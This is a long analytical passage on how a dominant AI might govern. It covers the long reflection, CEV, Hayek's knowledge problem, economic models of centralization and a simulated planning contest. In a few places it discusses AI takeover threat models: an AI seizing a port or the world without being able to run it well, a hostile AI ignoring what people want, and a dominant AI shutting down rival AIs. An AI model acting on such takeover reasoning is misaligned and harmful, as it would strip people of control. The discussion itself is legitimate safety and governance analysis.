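The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would let people do the reflecting themselves, in a "long reflection". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, defines this as a period, lasting perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which civilization works out what is ultimately of value before it makes irreversible decisions such as spreading to the stars (cited in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

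In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places the long reflection second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keeps it there. It then reflects, while avoiding bold actions that could lock in much of the future, such as re-engineering human biology. It sets out to achieve its potential only after this reflection. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes at length an interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. MacAskill's favourite cautionary example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery.

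Under this proposal, nobody makes the big plans until the debate is over, so nobody has to predict where reflection leads or plan from today's values. The proposal does require someone to prevent irreversible acts in the meantime, and most of the criticism has been about this requirement.

### Mill's experiments in living

Both proposals treat moral discovery as mainly a matter of thinking, whether by a computer or by ten billion people. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason for doubting this in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, which he called "experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others, because only practice shows what a way of life is worth.

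Mill thought people should consider custom, which records what experience has taught others. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or its lessons may not suit everyone. People differ so much in what pleases and hurts them that a life in which one person thrives can crush another. In *Utilitarianism*, he added that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have had both.

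Mill had been through an experiment of this kind himself. His father brought him up to be a reformer on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who measured everything by pleasure and pain. In his *Autobiography*, Mill recalls asking himself at twenty whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realizing that he would not. He fell into a depression that his teachers, who were among the cleverest people in England, had not foreseen. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that people find happiness only by aiming at something other than happiness.

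Applied to CEV, the objection is that nobody can work out in advance what people will come to value, because their values form as they live. This extends Hayek's claim about knowledge that does not exist yet from products to ways of life. The objection doesn't prove that prediction is impossible. A good enough model of the young Mill's brain might have forecast his depression, and we know only that the people around him did not.

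Yudkowsky's paper contains a partial answer. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, he wanted the AI to leave their options open and wait for them to decide. He doubted that there is a grand moral theory to discover, and wrote that we will probably have to reach the answer by making the decision, in which case extrapolating our volitions would not help. So if Mill is right about some part of life, a CEV that worked as Yudkowsky intended would leave people alone there.

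A procedure that has an AI wait when it is uncertain about values depends on how well the AI estimates that uncertainty. An AI that was confident but mistaken would underestimate its uncertainty and have no reason to wait. An AI would struggle to estimate how many good ways of life nobody has imagined, just as Hayek could not measure how much competition had discovered.

The AI might be able to run the experiments in simulation. Stocker cites an estimate that all the human minds in history have performed about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second, enough to simulate a million human histories every second. But simulations detailed enough to discover what a life is like by living it may well be people, and nobody would have asked for their consent. Stocker adds that if a reflection depended on creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, its philosophers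 might excuse this as Aristotle excused slavery.

Stocker also doubts that people philosophize better in isolation from events. Thucydides wanted to write a history for all time, but he could not have written it without living through a particular war. If a thinker's circumstances explain the mistakes in a great book, they may explain its insights too.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they are safe, well tested and willing to change their values in response to argument. The blogger fears AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. The blogger proposes that, if there are no moral facts, the AIs should decide like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as it would have supporters after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would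 end up believing that only total welfare matters, that theory would get half the seats. But someone would have to forecast this support, and Mill's objection is that such a forecast may be impossible.

### Whether ethical knowledge is like economic knowledge

A separate problem is that moral knowledge could already exist but be scattered among different people. Gogoll, who extends Hayek to software companies, gives the example of an insurer that sets prices by algorithm. When the program converts addresses into map locations, it brings each neighbourhood's demographic make-up into the risk scores. As with the cache that kept deleted data, the engineer considers this step routine, and the managers who might object have never heard of it.

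Telling staff to report anything with ethical implications doesn't solve this, because they would first have to recognize those implications. Even an engineer who notices the problem may be ignored, since colleagues who trust engineers about code discount their views on ethics. Gogoll therefore argues that the standard Hayekian remedy, letting the people on the spot decide, is not enough by itself.

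These examples help the critics of a dominant AI less than they might seem to. The insurer's problem is that different people know the two relevant facts, and a single system with access to both the program and the customers' complaints might well connect them. The insurer also needs to learn only what its software does, not that unfair pricing is wrong. Gogoll gives good reasons to think that ethically important facts are dispersed, but this is not evidence that people can discover what is right only by living it.

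The comparison with Hayek is weakest on the question of what is right. The price of tin is useful because it reflects how much other people want tin and what they will pay for it. Prices in the American slave markets of the 1850s were just as informative about what planters would pay, but they were no evidence that slavery was acceptable, and the enslaved people, who had the most at stake, could not bid. Goldstein and Salib concede a version of this point in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future. Economists' proofs of market efficiency concern preferences, so if pleasure or friendship is good for people whatever they prefer, an efficient market may not serve their welfare.

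Experiments in living provide better evidence than prices do, because someone who has tried two ways of life can explain what was wrong with one of them, even without money. But the explanation still comes from a participant, and a community that treats its animals cruelly may be happy with how it lives. Mill's argument is a good reason to let people experiment, but a much weaker reason to expect the experiments to settle moral questions about those who have no say in them. It is also disputed whether better societies would at least win out in competition.

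### Hanson against the long reflection

Hanson attacked Ord and MacAskill's idea in an October 2021 blog post titled *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He argued that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades people could undo their combined effect only with enormous effort. He thought that stopping this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord had hoped to make humanity safe with the bare minimum of binding international rules, but Hanson thought the reflection would need something that deserved the name "world government".

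He also argued that the reflection would itself change people's values. Many people who grew up in a static world of debate would come to think it ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the kind of value lock-in the plan was meant to avoid.

Stocker, whom Hanson quotes with approval, objects to the order of the stages. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the kind of decision the reflection was supposed to consider. Anyone who expects a huge reward for reaching the galaxy first also has a reason to break the truce, and only authoritarian institutions could stop them. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes a milder conclusion. The goals of reducing risk and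 keeping options open conflict throughout the process, so it may not make sense to separate them into two stages.

Some defenders replied that the reflection could permit very large changes, so long as people could reverse them in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much people would sacrifice to undo a change, and that with no limit on the sacrifice, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible. He is right that the difference is one of degree, but laws often deal with differences of degree. A country can rebuild its cities or repeal its constitution, but nobody can recall a self-copying probe that left for another galaxy a thousand years ago at close to the speed of light. A ban on a few acts as hard to undo as that launch would be much narrower than the regime Hanson describes, and he allowed that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be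 possible.

Others replied that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future in which competition wears away everything people care about. Hanson fears that competitive future much less, and said he would prefer a future of freely competing emulations of human brains to an eternal reflection. Part of this dispute is therefore about values, and facts about institutions will not resolve that part.

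### Growth during a reflection

Goldstein and Salib argue that economic growth brings radical change, and calculate that an economy growing at 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. A society could therefore spend 200 years preparing for such change only if it first prevented the growth.

The arithmetic is correct, since 1.03 to the power of 200 is about 369. But the conclusion follows only if an economy cannot grow that much without doing the irreversible things the reflection would postpone. A ban on settling other stars would not obviously stop people on Earth from getting much richer. Growth of 3% a year also could not last through the longer versions of the reflection. Over 10,000 years it would multiply the economy by about 10¹²⁸, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

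The objection is stronger if AI speeds up growth. A 369-fold increase is about eight and a half doublings. If the economy doubled every three months, which is within the range Hanson forecasts, it would grow that much in just over two years.

MacAskill (2026) replies in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that reflection could speed up as well, because superintelligence could supply so much thinking that the process need not take long in calendar time. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that does millions of years' worth of human reflection in an hour, and ask what happens if its conclusions differ vastly from what people believe. Forcing people to obey it would be illiberal. The liberal course would be to let the AI argue its case in public like anyone else, but it might persuade hardly anybody. Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to dismiss moral advice from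 AIs, and treats this as a reason to put the AIs in charge.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies have in a sense been holding a long reflection for centuries, through elections, markets and argument. If the proposal means only this, they don't see what it would add.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal he calls *viatopia*, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society might aim for abundance, low risk of catastrophe, open options and debates in which better arguments win, without first deciding what the best future is. MacAskill rejects utopian blueprints because each generation's utopia has tended to horrify later ones, which is much the same reason Hayek's followers reject them.

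Commenters on the essay questioned whether this avoids the problem. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society would first need an agreed way of judging them.

Goldstein and Salib's objection concerns the formal definition. MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Expected value is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Goldstein and Salib imagine two strategies:

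| Strategy | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group with good morals seizes power and ends democracy | 20% | 50% of the maximum | 10% |
| Society keeps markets and democracy | 100% | 45% of the maximum | 45% |

The liberal strategy is far better on average, but only seizing power offers any chance of crossing the 50% line. They say they are unsure which of the two MacAskill's view recommends.

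Their calculations are correct if a failed coup is worth nothing. The strategies would be equal only if a failed coup were worth nearly 44% of the maximum, almost as much as the liberal society.

The objection is unfair to MacAskill, though. It works only if aiming for viatopia means maximizing the chance of reaching the threshold, and he gives no such rule in his essay. He defines viatopia in terms of expected value, and by that measure the liberal society falls just short of a viatopia, while a society embarking on the coup is far from being one. He also allows for moral views on which no future brought about by a dictator, however benevolent, could count as near-best.

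MacAskill has even argued against this kind of rule elsewhere. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) criticizes Bostrom's principle that people should maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the same theme, imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse. Compared with a future where survival is certain and there is no world government, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Bostrom's principle still favours the world government, which the essay treats as a reason to reject the principle. Goldstein and Salib's example has the same structure.

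Goldstein and Salib still have a point about the 50% threshold. If a society chooses between strategies by expected value, that threshold is irrelevant. The society should take a guaranteed 49% over a guaranteed 45%, even though neither is a viatopia. MacAskill calls viatopia a "north star", and a politician who used it as a guide without reading the footnotes could easily make the mistake that Goldstein and Salib describe.

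## Whether an AI planner could obtain the knowledge it needs

An AI can't run people's affairs well without knowing their circumstances, however well it works out what they value. Drago and Laine apply Hayek's argument to this problem. They believe the most ambitious AI companies are trying to build a singleton, run either by one superintelligent system or by a steering committee. They expect AI to make central planning easier and more effective than it is now, but they argue that complete central control would be harder to achieve than it seems, worse to live under, and easier to resist.

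### Taking power and governing well

Drago and Laine think it would be harder for an AI planner to obtain the knowledge it needs because a huge amount of information about the world is missing from the internet and the other data that companies use to train AI. People also notice different parts of the world because they want different things, which leads them to different activities and friends. The copies in a planner made of a million copies of one AI might all look for the same things, just as identical people would produce monotonous ideas in a brainstorming session. A planner could reduce the problem by giving its copies different jobs and goals.

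They add that the planner's allocation problem is computationally difficult, but a footnote limits this claim to solving it *optimally*. No market solves it optimally either, and a planner would only have to do about as well as a market. The difficulty of finding an optimal plan is little evidence that matching a market would be difficult.

Such a system would be worse to live under partly because of the surveillance it would need. Also, earlier planners ruled through human bureaucracies, whereas an AI planner could use robots and other AIs to carry out its orders, so whoever was in charge would have less reason to care about ordinary people.

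This is hard to reconcile with the claim that central control would be easy to resist. Drago and Laine point out that people throughout history have resisted rulers who tried to monitor and plan them, citing James C. Scott, a political scientist who studied such resistance. But peasants who hid their grain or moved to the hills had some leverage, because the ruler needed their taxes and labour. If AI makes human labour obsolete, as Drago and Laine fear, people will have much less to withhold.

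For AI safety, the essay's most important point is that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well, because the two tasks require different knowledge. To seize a port, an AI needs to know who guards it, how to operate the cranes and where the electricity comes from. To run the port well, it also needs to know which of ten thousand cargoes are urgent and for whom, which changes every day. Scattered knowledge may make a takeover somewhat harder, since defenders can hide things from an attacker, but the attacker only has to win and can waste a great deal in doing so.

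An AI that doesn't care about people needs to know much less about them. If it wants to cover the continents with solar panels, it has to understand sunlight and silicon, but it can ignore what people want. The knowledge problem is therefore most serious for a benevolent dominant AI. If the critique is right, such an AI would govern badly in some respects, but the knowledge problem would do almost nothing to protect people from a hostile one.

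### A model of who should make decisions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask when a central office should control things and when the people on the spot should. They build on an economic theory of the firm in which ownership matters because contracts can't cover every situation.

One of their examples is a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers. The model has three stages:

1. The three parties agree on who will own the cafés. Either headquarters owns both, or each manager owns one.
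2. Each party decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. The cafés earn money, and the parties divide it by the *Shapley value*. This gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join the venture one at a time, taken over every possible order.

A manager can work alone, with headquarters, or with everybody, but the two managers can't form a partnership without headquarters. Each party bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so everyone tends to do too little. An ownership arrangement that gives people more reason to work therefore raises the total.

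Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The first, λ, measures how much more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager who owns a café could still get without headquarters.

Let V be the value of a little more effort from a manager who works with headquarters and one café, and let G be its value when all three parties work together. Averaging over the six possible orders gives the manager's reward for that effort:

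| Owner of the cafés | Manager's reward for extra effort |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | ⅓G + ⅙λV |
| The managers | ⅓G + ⅙V + ½αV |

The reward is larger under headquarters when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. If they can keep half the value of their effort, coordination has to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also produce more at a lower λ if headquarters contributes a lot.

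Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's idea of local knowledge to the model. Each manager has knowledge without which that manager's café is worthless, and the model assumes at first that nobody else can possess it. Headquarters now gains nothing from owning both cafés, because if it falls out with one manager, it has two buildings and the knowledge to run only one of them. The managers also lose what they could have earned on their own if headquarters owns the cafés. Manager ownership is therefore better however large λ is.

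AI changes this result through the two channels mentioned earlier, the first of which is copying local know-how. Software can digitize old records, learn the habits of expert workers from transcripts, and find patterns in data that no person could list. Once headquarters can hold the knowledge as well as the café, the earlier condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again.

The second channel is processing capacity. Suppose there are N identical cafés, but headquarters can keep track of only K of them at once. Central ownership is then better if

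λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, an α of 0.5 and a headquarters that can follow 20 of them, λ has to exceed about 7.6. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.5.

The mathematics is sound, but some of its assumptions matter a great deal for the argument about a dominant AI. All three parties choose the owner together, so nobody seizes ownership. They agree on what counts as output, so the model leaves out the question of what an AI should be aligned to. The managers stay in the business and keep learning about their neighbourhoods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization may leave people with less reason to acquire skills, but this doesn't follow from their first condition. When λ exceeds 1 + 3α, managers have more reason to make an effort under central ownership. The warning fits cases below that threshold, where managers make less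 effort but central ownership is still better because of what headquarters contributes.

The café chain also operates inside a market. Headquarters knows what flour and rent cost because other people are bidding for them. *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lambert and Fegley, 2023) returns to Mises's point that a planner who owned everything would have no such prices. A faster computer would not supply them. A model of how large a firm should be therefore can't show by itself that one firm could replace the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig claim only that AI implies significantly more centralization.

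### When local control survives

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay local. People may remain better than AIs at reading faces, handling rare situations with little data, and understanding unusual tastes. Even if AIs make every decision, some may have to be made locally because signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a drone in combat may have milliseconds to react. AIs also can't foresee every situation, so those on the spot may need authority to deal with surprises. The law may require a human pilot or doctor, and people may want a human judge. Local control may also work better when conditions change quickly.

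Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. But in the abstract of their published chapter, they say only that AI "can shift" the best place for control, and they mention choices that could still favour decentralization. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the chapter, Goldfarb likewise credits their model with highlighting a possibility.

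The model already includes one of those possibilities, that AI lets headquarters send its knowledge to the managers, which can make local control workable where it wasn't before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think central control would still work better where cafés depend heavily on one another. But they treat λ, which measures the particular benefit of having headquarters do the coordinating, as given. If AI assistants let the managers coordinate with each other, λ could fall towards 1.

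Their evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to give away free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers made less than 15% of the industry's sales in the 1970s and now make over 40%.

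This shows that computers can move decisions out of stores, although retail concentration has other causes too. It is weaker evidence about a planner without rivals, because if headquarters sends a store too many oatmeal and raisin biscuits, customers can shop elsewhere and the loss shows up in the accounts.

Acemoglu thinks the idea of AI running a socialist economy answers Hayek only superficially, because it addresses how information is processed and not how it is created. He worries more that markets may stop keeping information dispersed. Writing in 2023, he imagined a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model, supplied by Google or Microsoft. He still wants decentralization, but he thinks it may now require regulation, which people who cite Hayek usually oppose. This is a problem for critics who assume that competition among AI companies will keep knowledge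 dispersed.

### An illustration with 100 towns

A toy example with invented numbers helps show what AI would have to improve. In it, 100 towns must each choose how late to run their buses, on a scale from 0 to 10. The towns' best settings are spread evenly across the scale, and a town's loss is the square of the distance between its actual setting and its best one. A town whose best setting is 8 loses 9 if its setting is 5.

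| Who decides | Average loss per town |
|---|---|
| A planner who sets every town to 5 | 8.33 |
| A planner who follows reports with error variance v | v |
| Each town for itself | c |

The first figure is the variance of numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10. In the second row, v is the average squared error in what the planner hears about each town. In the third, every town gets its own setting right but has a coordination loss, c, because its last bus may miss the connection in the next town. The planner does better than local choice when v is below c.

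Suppose c is 2. If the reports are typically off by 3, v is 9, and the planner would do better to ignore them and set everything to 5. If they are off by 2, v is 4, and planning does better than the uniform setting but worse than local choice. If they are off by 1, v is 1, and planning does better than both.

A planner can reduce its loss by allowing for noise in the reports. If a noisy report puts a town at 10, the truth is probably closer to the middle, so the planner should move the setting part of the way back towards 5. The best adjustment of this kind cuts the loss from v to 8.33v/(8.33 + v). When v is 4, the loss is 2.7. If c is 2, planning now does better as long as v is below about 2.6, so the planner's information can be somewhat worse than in the simple comparison.

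AI lowers v by gathering more reports and interpreting them better. But it may also lower c, because the towns' own AI agents might agree on connections among themselves, as in Séb Krier's proposal for bargaining among personal AI agents. So even in this simple world, whether AI favours the planner depends on which of the two costs falls faster.

Misreporting is a different problem, because better arithmetic doesn't fix it. Suppose honest reports are exact, but half the towns add 4 to get a longer service. A planner who knows the average exaggeration can subtract 2 from every report, but its estimates are still 2 too high in the dishonest towns and 2 too low in the honest ones, for an average loss of 4. To do better, it has to find out which towns are lying. Human Progress, a website that defends free markets, notes that people may also change their behavior. Entrepreneurs who expect expropriation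 stop investing, and consumers hoard or barter, so planning itself makes the planner's data less reliable. More sensors would help, but they would bring back the surveillance that Drago and Laine fear.

Finally, suppose ten of the towns would be best off with a setting of 14, a new kind of night service that nobody has tried or thought to ask for. A planner with perfect reports would give each of these towns the best setting anyone knows about. If that is 10, each town loses 16, even though v, which measures errors about known settings, is zero. Since the towns don't know about 14 either, letting them choose helps only if one of them tries it and others notice. The planner could also order experiments, so its disadvantage depends on whether it would think to test what an eccentric town council would try.

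### Alertness and the Walkman

The Cosmos Institute regards this last kind of knowledge as the planner's main obstacle. Its 2026 essay replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig borrows a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother can't calm her teething child. A door-to-door salesman sells her a colourful toy for five dollars, and it delights the child. She then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar.

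The mother had all the facts but wasn't moved to act on them. Kirzner calls what she lacked *alertness*. The Cosmos Institute argues that a planner who collected every fact about production and every consumer's preferences would be in the same position. An entrepreneur acts on a suspected opportunity that nobody has recognized yet, rather than on conclusions drawn from known data.

But the story is a poor example for the argument. The child's distress, the marbles and the container were all known, and computers could plausibly be good at searching combinations of familiar things for one that solves a familiar problem. Alertness may be hard to program, but the person who lacked it was a human in a market economy, so the story doesn't show that people have special access to it.

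The Walkman is a better example. Sony's surveys and objections from the rest of the company were obstacles to its launch, but Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. The Cosmos Institute concludes that no amount of data about what consumers *said* they wanted would have produced the Walkman.

That is probably right about surveys. But Morita also had evidence of what people did, and an AI could have watched them carry stereos to the beach too. He also didn't need many people to agree before he went ahead, and he overruled his colleagues as a planner might. The important difference is that customers could refuse to buy the Walkman, Sony would have lost money if they had, and other companies were free to back different ideas. An AI planner could copy part of this by offering new products and letting people turn them down. But if it chose every experiment itself, it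 would still miss whatever it considered not worth trying.

*Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate* (Phelan and Wenzel, 2023) assumes a planner with data unlimited in volume, speed and variety. It concludes that this would still not solve the problem of economic calculation, because the market process does more than gather scattered information. The market may also create new knowledge by trying things, as it did with the Walkman. The paper's conclusion follows less easily if the planner can also experiment, since it could then learn things that data about the present doesn't contain.

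### Whether machines can learn situated judgment

The Cosmos Institute makes the more ambitious claim that only someone embedded in a situation can notice when the usual categories no longer fit. Its example is the bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower. She knows the town, and her reputation suffers if she lends badly. Her own questions and tone bring out some of the evidence during the conversation. She also has to weigh her relationship with the borrower against her duties to the bank, and she can't reduce them to a single score.

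It also argues that an AI trained to replace her would always depend on earlier human judgments, because somebody has to decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake. If the bank tells the system to look for signs of trustworthiness, it has already made part of the judgment it wanted the system to learn.

A bank's records show whether people who received loans paid them back, but not whether the people the manager turned away would have done so. An AI trained on these records therefore can't learn from them which applicants she was wrong to refuse. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some people it expects to default.

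But this limit applies only to one set of records. A system could learn from video and sound without anyone telling it which gestures matter, and it could ask its own questions and learn from the answers. The bank manager also learned what an honest borrower looks like from her employer, her colleagues and her own mistakes, and her judgment is still good, so inherited categories don't rule out good judgment.

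The Cosmos Institute anticipates part of this reply. It accepts that an AI trained by trial and error might acquire something like a personal stake and might absorb tacit knowledge without anyone specifying what to look for. It then asks whether the AI could reproduce the tension that makes the manager attentive. That is the wrong test for a planner, which only needs to make good loans. If the AI's loans went bad less often than the manager's and it wrongly refused fewer people, the economic argument would fail even if the AI felt no tension.

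In *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that data are an incomplete substitute for knowledge, which also requires perception and judgment. She quotes the economist Steven Phelan's point that machines make poor entrepreneurs because people have to tell them what to care about. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could discover what goods are worth to people by computation alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could pursue a goal people had given it. A pension fund manager, for example, can invest clients' money well without caring about their retirement.

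In *AI and Political Economy*, Gregory Robson and Justin Tosi go furthest, saying that a planner would have to track the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy in real time, which they call impossible. They reject planning from basic human needs as a shortcut, because even the value of water depends on what people would give up for it. They say the planner would also have to model other AIs, including how each one models the others.

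They set too high a standard. Markets work without anybody modelling every brain, and in the example of the towns, a planner does better once its errors do less harm than local choice does, which can happen well before they reach zero. The point about other AIs is stronger, but it applies to a planner in a world with many independent AIs. A dominant AI could shut its rivals down or replace them with copies of itself, which would make its modelling easier but leave everyone else worse off.

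Predictions about what machines can't do also have a poor record, as one reader pointed out in response to the Cosmos Institute's remark that AI excels at chess but falters in complicated social games. The same reader noted that the institute's essay gives reasons to doubt *total* planning, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose view it disputes, predict only much more centralization than today. The reader added that neither a human body nor an ant colony has a central planner for all its cells, yet the body is far more centralized. Another reader warned that a state with better sensors and language models could do significant damage by planning only part of society.

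The essay fairly places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to abolish the price system. An entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that dismantles its markets may be unable to go back. The plan would also replace the economy that the planner had to learn from, and old price data would soon be out of date. But the burden of proof doesn't determine what a dominant AI would be able to do, and somebody might build one without first convincing economists that it would run the economy well.

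### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 industries and 140 firms, and ran a planner and two kinds of market in each economy.

The planner receives a slightly noisy estimate of what people want, adjusted with local information. It then works out how much each industry has to produce, including what other industries will use. Making steel takes coal, and mining coal takes steel. It also gives priority to essential goods. The market runs for ten rounds, in which firms respond to profits while prices rise in shortages and fall in surpluses. The "meta-market" smooths its prices more than the market does and receives extra supply as a hedge against shortages. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, violations of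 rights and pollution, and repeats the scoring with different weights.

| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

Lower scores are better, and the planner had the lowest score in every economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the market and 67% for the meta-market. Fernández Salguero also had the program search for combinations of shocks, such as cyberattacks and transport failures, that would make the planner do worse than the meta-market. It found none, but the search ran for only eighteen steps in each of five types of economy. The closest case was an economy short of capacity, where the planner's score under one set of weights reached 96%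 of the meta-market's.

Fernández Salguero then explains why this isn't evidence that planning works better. The program assigns firms to industries at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries have no firm. New firms can't enter those industries, however high prices rise. The planner sets a production target for every industry, using the full table of which industries supply which others. The firms never use that table. This may help them, since they can produce without buying any inputs, but it means that the planner and the firms are not operating in the same economy.

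The scoring also favors the planner. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could detect any. The planner's rule of raising essential supplies to at least 94% of demand, where capacity allows, closely matches one of the program's scoring measures. The simulated markets have no comparable rule, even though a real market economy can have emergency reserves and public purchasing. A test of honest reporting used penalties strong enough to make lying unprofitable and an audit signal that nobody could corrupt. Despite the title, the simulation contains no polycentric planning, because the regions make no decisions of their own.

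The simulation's most serious flaw as a test of the knowledge problem is that it gives the planner most of the knowledge it would need to obtain. The planner's estimates of demand are off by about 3% on average because the programmer chose the noise level, and the planner receives local information that Hayek thought it would struggle to get. In the example of the towns, this amounts to setting v close to zero before the contest begins. Nobody in the simulation invents products, and innovation appears only as a penalty in the score. Fernández Salguero recommends a new version in which planners and firms have the same technology, know only what they could realistically find out, and can both innovate.

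In a separate test, a computer solved the supply equations for 2,600 linked industries in less than a hundredth of a second, and this result does carry over to real economies. Lange was right that computers could handle the arithmetic, at least once someone has supplied the numbers.

### Planning through prices

A dominant AI would have options between planning everything and leaving markets alone. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, compares several ways the AI might run an economy. If Max tells everyone what to produce, the people who carry out his orders may hide what they can do or work less hard than they could, because they have interests of their own. More computing doesn't remove this problem, which was one of those that hampered historical planning.

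In the most promising version, markets set prices and Max adjusts them with taxes and subsidies. Economists call these Pigovian when they make people pay for harm they cause to others, or reward them for benefits. If a power station's smoke makes its neighbours ill, Max adds a tax equal to the damage. Its owners can then decide whether to clean up, move or close. Max doesn't have to know which would be cheapest, because the tax gives the owners a reason to find out.

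This arrangement avoids much of Hayek's argument about circumstances. Max could use the knowledge in market prices without collecting all of it himself, and entrepreneurs could still try things he had not thought of. He would still have to know how much harm the smoke does and what clean air is worth to people who can't buy it separately. *Max* lists other problems that computing power doesn't solve, including how to maintain variety and innovation, who defines the social welfare that Max tries to increase, and whether that definition is compatible with democratic control.

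## Two designs from decentralized technology: Gaming the Future and defensive acceleration

An AI like Max leaves markets running and corrects their prices with taxes, but it is still one system in charge of everyone's taxes. Some people who build decentralized software want no such system, and two of their proposals describe in unusual detail what would replace it.

*Gaming the Future* is a book by the computer scientist Mark S. Miller with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies. Vitalik Buterin put forward defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together so that no single operator can rewrite it. The two designs have a lot in common, and Duettmann (2024), in an overview of the revised edition also titled *Gaming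 the Future*, recommends the book to people interested in d/acc.

### Civilization as a superintelligence

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann claim that civilization is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests. They borrow their test of intelligence from the Agoric papers, which Miller wrote with the engineer Eric Drexler in the 1980s. As Duettmann (2025) explains in *Skim the Manual*, you put something in a box, pass problems in through a window and offer rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy but won't respond to the reward. A person will solve many more kinds of problems, and an industrial civilization will solve vastly more than any person.

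Civilization manages this because people can rely on what others know. When you post a parcel, the clerk doesn't need to know that it's a birthday present for your father, and you don't need to know the flight schedules. Programmers divide software into parts for the same reason. Although all the parts of a program serve one owner, nobody could keep track of them if each could interfere with all the others. Duettmann concludes that scattered knowledge is an obstacle even among people who want to help one another.

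That is a useful addition to Hayek, but it doesn't count against a dominant AI as such. If one owner's software works better when programmers divide it into specialists, a dominant AI could divide itself the same way and remain dominant.

The claim that civilization is *aligned* depends on consent. People generally agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a society that runs on voluntary deals should tend to move towards outcomes that are better for some people and worse for nobody. As evidence, the book cites long-run improvements in health, education and income. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 about one in ten did.

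Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit*, was named for the belief that people can design a social order to suit their wishes. *Welcome New Players*, Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, applies the phrase to anyone who hopes to design an intelligent agent that works better than a framework in which many agents cooperate. It suggests extending civilization's rules to cover AIs instead of replacing civilization with such an agent. On this view, civilization is safe partly because it has no utility function, so nobody has to choose the right one.

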